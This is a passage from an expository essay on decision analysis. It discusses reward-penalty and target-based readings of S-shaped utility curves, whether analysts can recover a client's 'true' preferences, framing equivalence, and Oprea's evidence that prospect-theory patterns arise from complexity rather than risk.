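The case for respecting the curve starts from the possibility that a loss really is worse for the client than the missing money. Harvey built a model for such clients. He reasoned that someone who loses money may also feel embarrassed, and an employee may lose standing with superiors, whether the loss is large or small. In his reward-penalty model, the analyst puts a price on these effects. A gain of any size brings an extra reward worth ρ dollars, and a loss of any size brings an extra penalty worth π dollars. If u is the client's ordinary utility curve, her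 utility for a change x is

- u(x + ρ) if x is a gain,
- u(0) if nothing changes,
- u(x − π) if x is a loss.

The client can be risk averse about money throughout. Her unusual choices come from the jumps at zero. Suppose she is almost neutral toward risk, any loss carries an added penalty π of $21, and she must choose between a sure loss of $20 and an even chance of losing $40 or nothing. The sure loss costs her $41, including the penalty. The gamble costs her $61 half the time, or $30.50 on average, so she takes it.

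Harvey reproduced the 1981 choices with a client, using a reward of $7 and a penalty of $21. Her risk tolerance is about $18,600, so she is only mildly cautious about money itself. Each of her choices maximizes expected utility, but together they violate framing consistency because the zero point matters to her.

The model's predictions also differ from those of a smooth value function. If both options are certain to end in a loss, the client incurs the penalty either way, so only her ordinary risk aversion affects her choice. She should prefer a sure loss of $750 to an even chance of losing $500 or $1,000, while a curve that is convex for losses implies that she should prefer the gamble. If her risk aversion falls as her wealth rises and her utility has no lower limit, she also avoids risk when the possible losses are large enough, even if the gamble gives her a chance to break even. Most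 of the managers in the 1980 study did this when a loss might ruin their firm. If π is larger than ρ, she refuses every even chance of winning or losing the same sum.

These predictions matter because adding feelings to the outcomes can explain almost any choice, a criticism Tversky had made in 1977. Harvey answered that fixed amounts for ρ and π make the model specific enough to test. He had not tested it, and his purpose was to help clients who regard these feelings as important, not to predict what most people do.

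He warned that respecting such feelings may serve only the person who has them. For example, suppose a manager can close a failing project at a loss of $5 million or continue it, with an even chance of losing $12 million or breaking even. Continuing costs the company $1 million more on average. If the manager would give up $3 million of the company's money to avoid reporting a loss, closing counts as −$8 million for him and continuing as −$7.5 million on average. If he has no other concern about risk, he will continue the project to protect his reputation.

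For decisions like this, Harvey advised running the analysis twice, once with the reward and penalty and once without. Comparing the results shows the manager that the fear of blame determines the choice, and what it costs the company. Harvey thought an organization might do best to use the preferences of an imagined person who represents it as a whole. He cited a similar argument by David Bell, who had himself written models of regret and disappointment, that it may be right to ignore the factors expected utility omits.

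### The curve as a chance of reaching a target

An S-shaped curve can also describe a client who only wants to reach some target but does not know exactly where it lies. Bordley and LiCalzi developed this reading in *Decision Analysis Using Targets Instead of Utility Functions* (2000). If F(x) is the probability that the target is at or below x, then a gamble with outcomes xᵢ and probabilities pᵢ reaches the target with probability

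p₁F(x₁) + p₂F(x₂) + …

This is the formula for expected utility, with F in place of the utility curve. Conversely, any increasing, bounded utility curve can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and read as the probability of having reached some uncertain target. The target must be independent of the gamble, since otherwise F(x) would depend on which gamble the client chose.

If the target has a single most likely value and the probability falls steadily on either side of it, F is convex below that value and concave above it. Suppose a manager needs to satisfy a board whose minimum acceptable profit lies between −$2 million and $1 million. The most likely minimum is zero, and the probability falls linearly on each side.

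| Profit | −$2m | −$1m | −$0.5m | 0 | $0.25m | $0.5m | $1m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of satisfying the board | 0% | 17% | 38% | 67% | 81% | 92% | 100% |

The manager should take a sure profit of $250,000, which gives him an 81% chance of meeting the board's minimum, over an even chance of $500,000 or nothing, which gives him 79%. But he should take an even chance of losing $1 million or nothing (42%) over a sure loss of $500,000 (38%). He also seems loss averse, because a loss of $1 million lowers his chances by 50 percentage points and a gain of $1 million raises them by 33. He seems so because he believes the board is more likely to have set its minimum a little below zero than above it, not because he has special feelings about losses.

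Under this reading, the analyst can ask what the client needs the money for and how likely various sums are to be enough, instead of eliciting certainty equivalents. The curve is coherent if the board's minimum is a fixed sum of final wealth, because F is then a utility of wealth and redescribing the options does not change their ranking. If the minimum moves whenever someone rewords the question, the framing reversals return.

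The reading explains choices about small bets less well. In the example, the curve has the same slope just above zero as just below it, so the manager should accept an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. A kink at zero would require the probability to drop abruptly there, as it might if the board were known to be lenient about losses but almost never to demand a profit.

### Is there a true preference to recover?

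Correcting a client's answers assumes that she has consistent preferences and that the questions distort them. *Prospect Theory* described the departures from expected utility as mistakes that people would want to fix, but Kahneman and Tversky had noted in 1977 that many people keep their answers to Allais's problems after someone shows them the conflict with the axioms. According to Sugden's *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024), Kahneman later rejected the economist Charles Plott's hypothesis that people have consistent preferences that they discover, although it resembled the argument of *Prospect Theory*. Later still, he endorsed libertarian paternalism, which aims to steer people toward their "true" preferences without limiting their options.

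Critics question whether people have true preferences behind the distortions. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) objects that such corrections treat a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. This approach relies on psychology to explain every departure from rationality but doesn't explain how the inner agent came to be rational. Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, describes a divided field in which some scholars find the idea of recovering a person's real preferences familiar and others find it incoherent.

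The axioms of expected utility do not determine which of a person's conflicting preferences is the true one. They require her choices to be consistent with one another, but many different sets of choices are. If she takes the sure 1,500 when the question mentions gains and gambles when it mentions losses, she can become consistent by changing either answer. The 2001 correction keeps her utility curve and discards her loss aversion, a choice based on the theory rather than on her own judgment.

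Her preferences may also have gaps. Bleichrodt pointed out that if people always take one of the available options as their reference point, their choices can never reveal how they rank two options that are both worse than that reference point. A patient who measures from her current treatment and finds two new treatments worse will keep what she has, so her choices from that starting point can't show which of the two she prefers.

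*Merely means paternalist prospect theory and debiased welfare analysis* argues that if a client has no true preference, or nobody can recover it, an adviser who wants to help the client achieve their own ends may have no standard that is both the client's own and leads to a definite recommendation.

The corrected utilities can still be useful even if they are not anyone's true preferences. A health agency that has to divide its budget among patients and explain its decisions needs consistent weights for different illnesses. It can adopt corrected weights as a reasonable summary of what citizens care about, and take responsibility for the choices made in producing them. This argument is weaker for a private client, who doesn't have to give anyone a consistent account of her choices and may want to know why the analyst changed her answers.

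### Must equivalent descriptions count as equal?

The strongest reason to call reference dependence an error is that describing an outcome differently does not change what a person receives. Someone who chooses differently when an analyst describes the same final sums in a new way cannot be getting what she wants both times, unless the description itself matters to her.

*Rational Versus Plausible Accounting Equivalences in Preference Judgments* (Luce, 1990) divides expected utility into four principles. Preferences must not run in a circle. Replacing a prize with a better one must improve a gamble, and so must making the better prize more likely. Two gambles that give the same outcomes under the same conditions must be equally good, however they are described. The paper examines this last principle, which Luce accepted as part of rationality but considered the least studied and the least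 plausible as a description of real people's choices.

Luce also thought that theorists often assume, without noticing, that people reduce a gamble played in stages to its overall probabilities. An economist who represents a gamble as a list of sums and probabilities has already assumed that people treat a 25% chance of an 80% chance of a prize as a 20% chance of that prize. In Luce's view, the usual demonstrations of Allais's paradox cannot show that people violate the principle that a better prize makes a gamble better, because they present the gambles only in this reduced form. The little evidence about gambles described in stages suggested that people do respect the principle. On this reading, people may instead fail to see that the two forms are equivalent.

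If a client contradicts herself only because she does not understand a complicated description of a gamble, the analyst can lay the gamble out in stages and explain how they combine. Luce noted that anyone who has taught decision theory knows how hard students find this. His argument does not support a client who understands that two descriptions are equivalent and still wants to treat them differently.

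The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defended some clients of that kind in *Frame It Again* (2020). In one of his examples, Agamemnon must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia before his fleet can sail to Troy. He would rather obey the goddess Artemis than fail his ships and people, and would rather fail them than murder his daughter, though he knows that obeying Artemis and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez argued that Agamemnon is not confused, because each description brings out real reasons that the other leaves in the background, and a rational person may respond to both.

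The example shows that a person can knowingly value one act differently under two descriptions. It is less clear that she can act well on such preferences, since Agamemnon still has to decide. The defense also depends on each description bringing out a reason. "Reporting a loss" may do that for a manager whose career depends on the report. It is hard to find such a reason in the 1979 question about an imaginary bonus, where the two versions differ only in how much of the money the experimenter mentions first. In Harvey's model, the manager's embarrassment is instead part of the outcome. Closing the project with embarrassment and closing it without are then different outcomes, so nobody has to value one outcome in two ways.

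### The same patterns without risk

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024), Ryan Oprea reported that people showed loss aversion and probability weighting even in tasks that involved no losses and no probabilities. If so, it is hard to regard these patterns as attitudes to risk. He described each lottery as 100 boxes containing money, one of which would be opened at random. The lottery's "mirror" paid the average of the same 100 boxes for certain. If 10 boxes hold $25 and the others are empty, the lottery is a 10% chance of $25 and the mirror is a sure $2.50.

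Attitudes to risk are irrelevant to a mirror, so anyone who prefers more money should value it at exactly what it pays. But participants tended to overvalue mirrors corresponding to small chances and undervalue those corresponding to large ones, much as they did with the lotteries. They also showed apparent loss aversion in mirrors where they could not lose anything. Those who made these errors were more likely to show the same patterns with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of the evidence for prospect theory reflects the difficulty of combining many pieces of information into one value.

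If he is right, the case for correction becomes much stronger. Nobody has a considered preference for receiving $2 over receiving $2.50, so an analyst who respected such an answer would only preserve a mistake.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues disputed the result in a published comment. They reanalyzed the data and found that about three-quarters of the participants had made at least one error on the questions that tested whether they understood the instructions. The other participants valued the mirrors at close to what the mirrors paid, but their valuations of the lotteries still followed prospect theory. On this account, the valuations of mirrors and lotteries looked similar only because many participants had mistaken the mirrors for lotteries.

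Oprea defended his conclusion in a reply. Much of the disagreement depends on why participants made errors on the test questions. If a participant mistook a sure payment for a gamble, her answers are not evidence about complexity, and it is right to leave them out. But people who have trouble with the instructions probably also find it hard to work out what a lottery is worth, so removing them leaves a group that is unusually good at such tasks. Even in that group the prospect theory pattern appeared with lotteries, which suggests that complexity is not the whole explanation.

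An analyst can apply the same idea to one client by describing a sure payment in the same format as the gambles and asking what it is worth. A client who gets it wrong needs help with the arithmetic before the analyst can treat her other answers as preferences. If she gets it right and still wants to avoid a loss at a price she understands, the analyst has no arithmetic mistake to correct.
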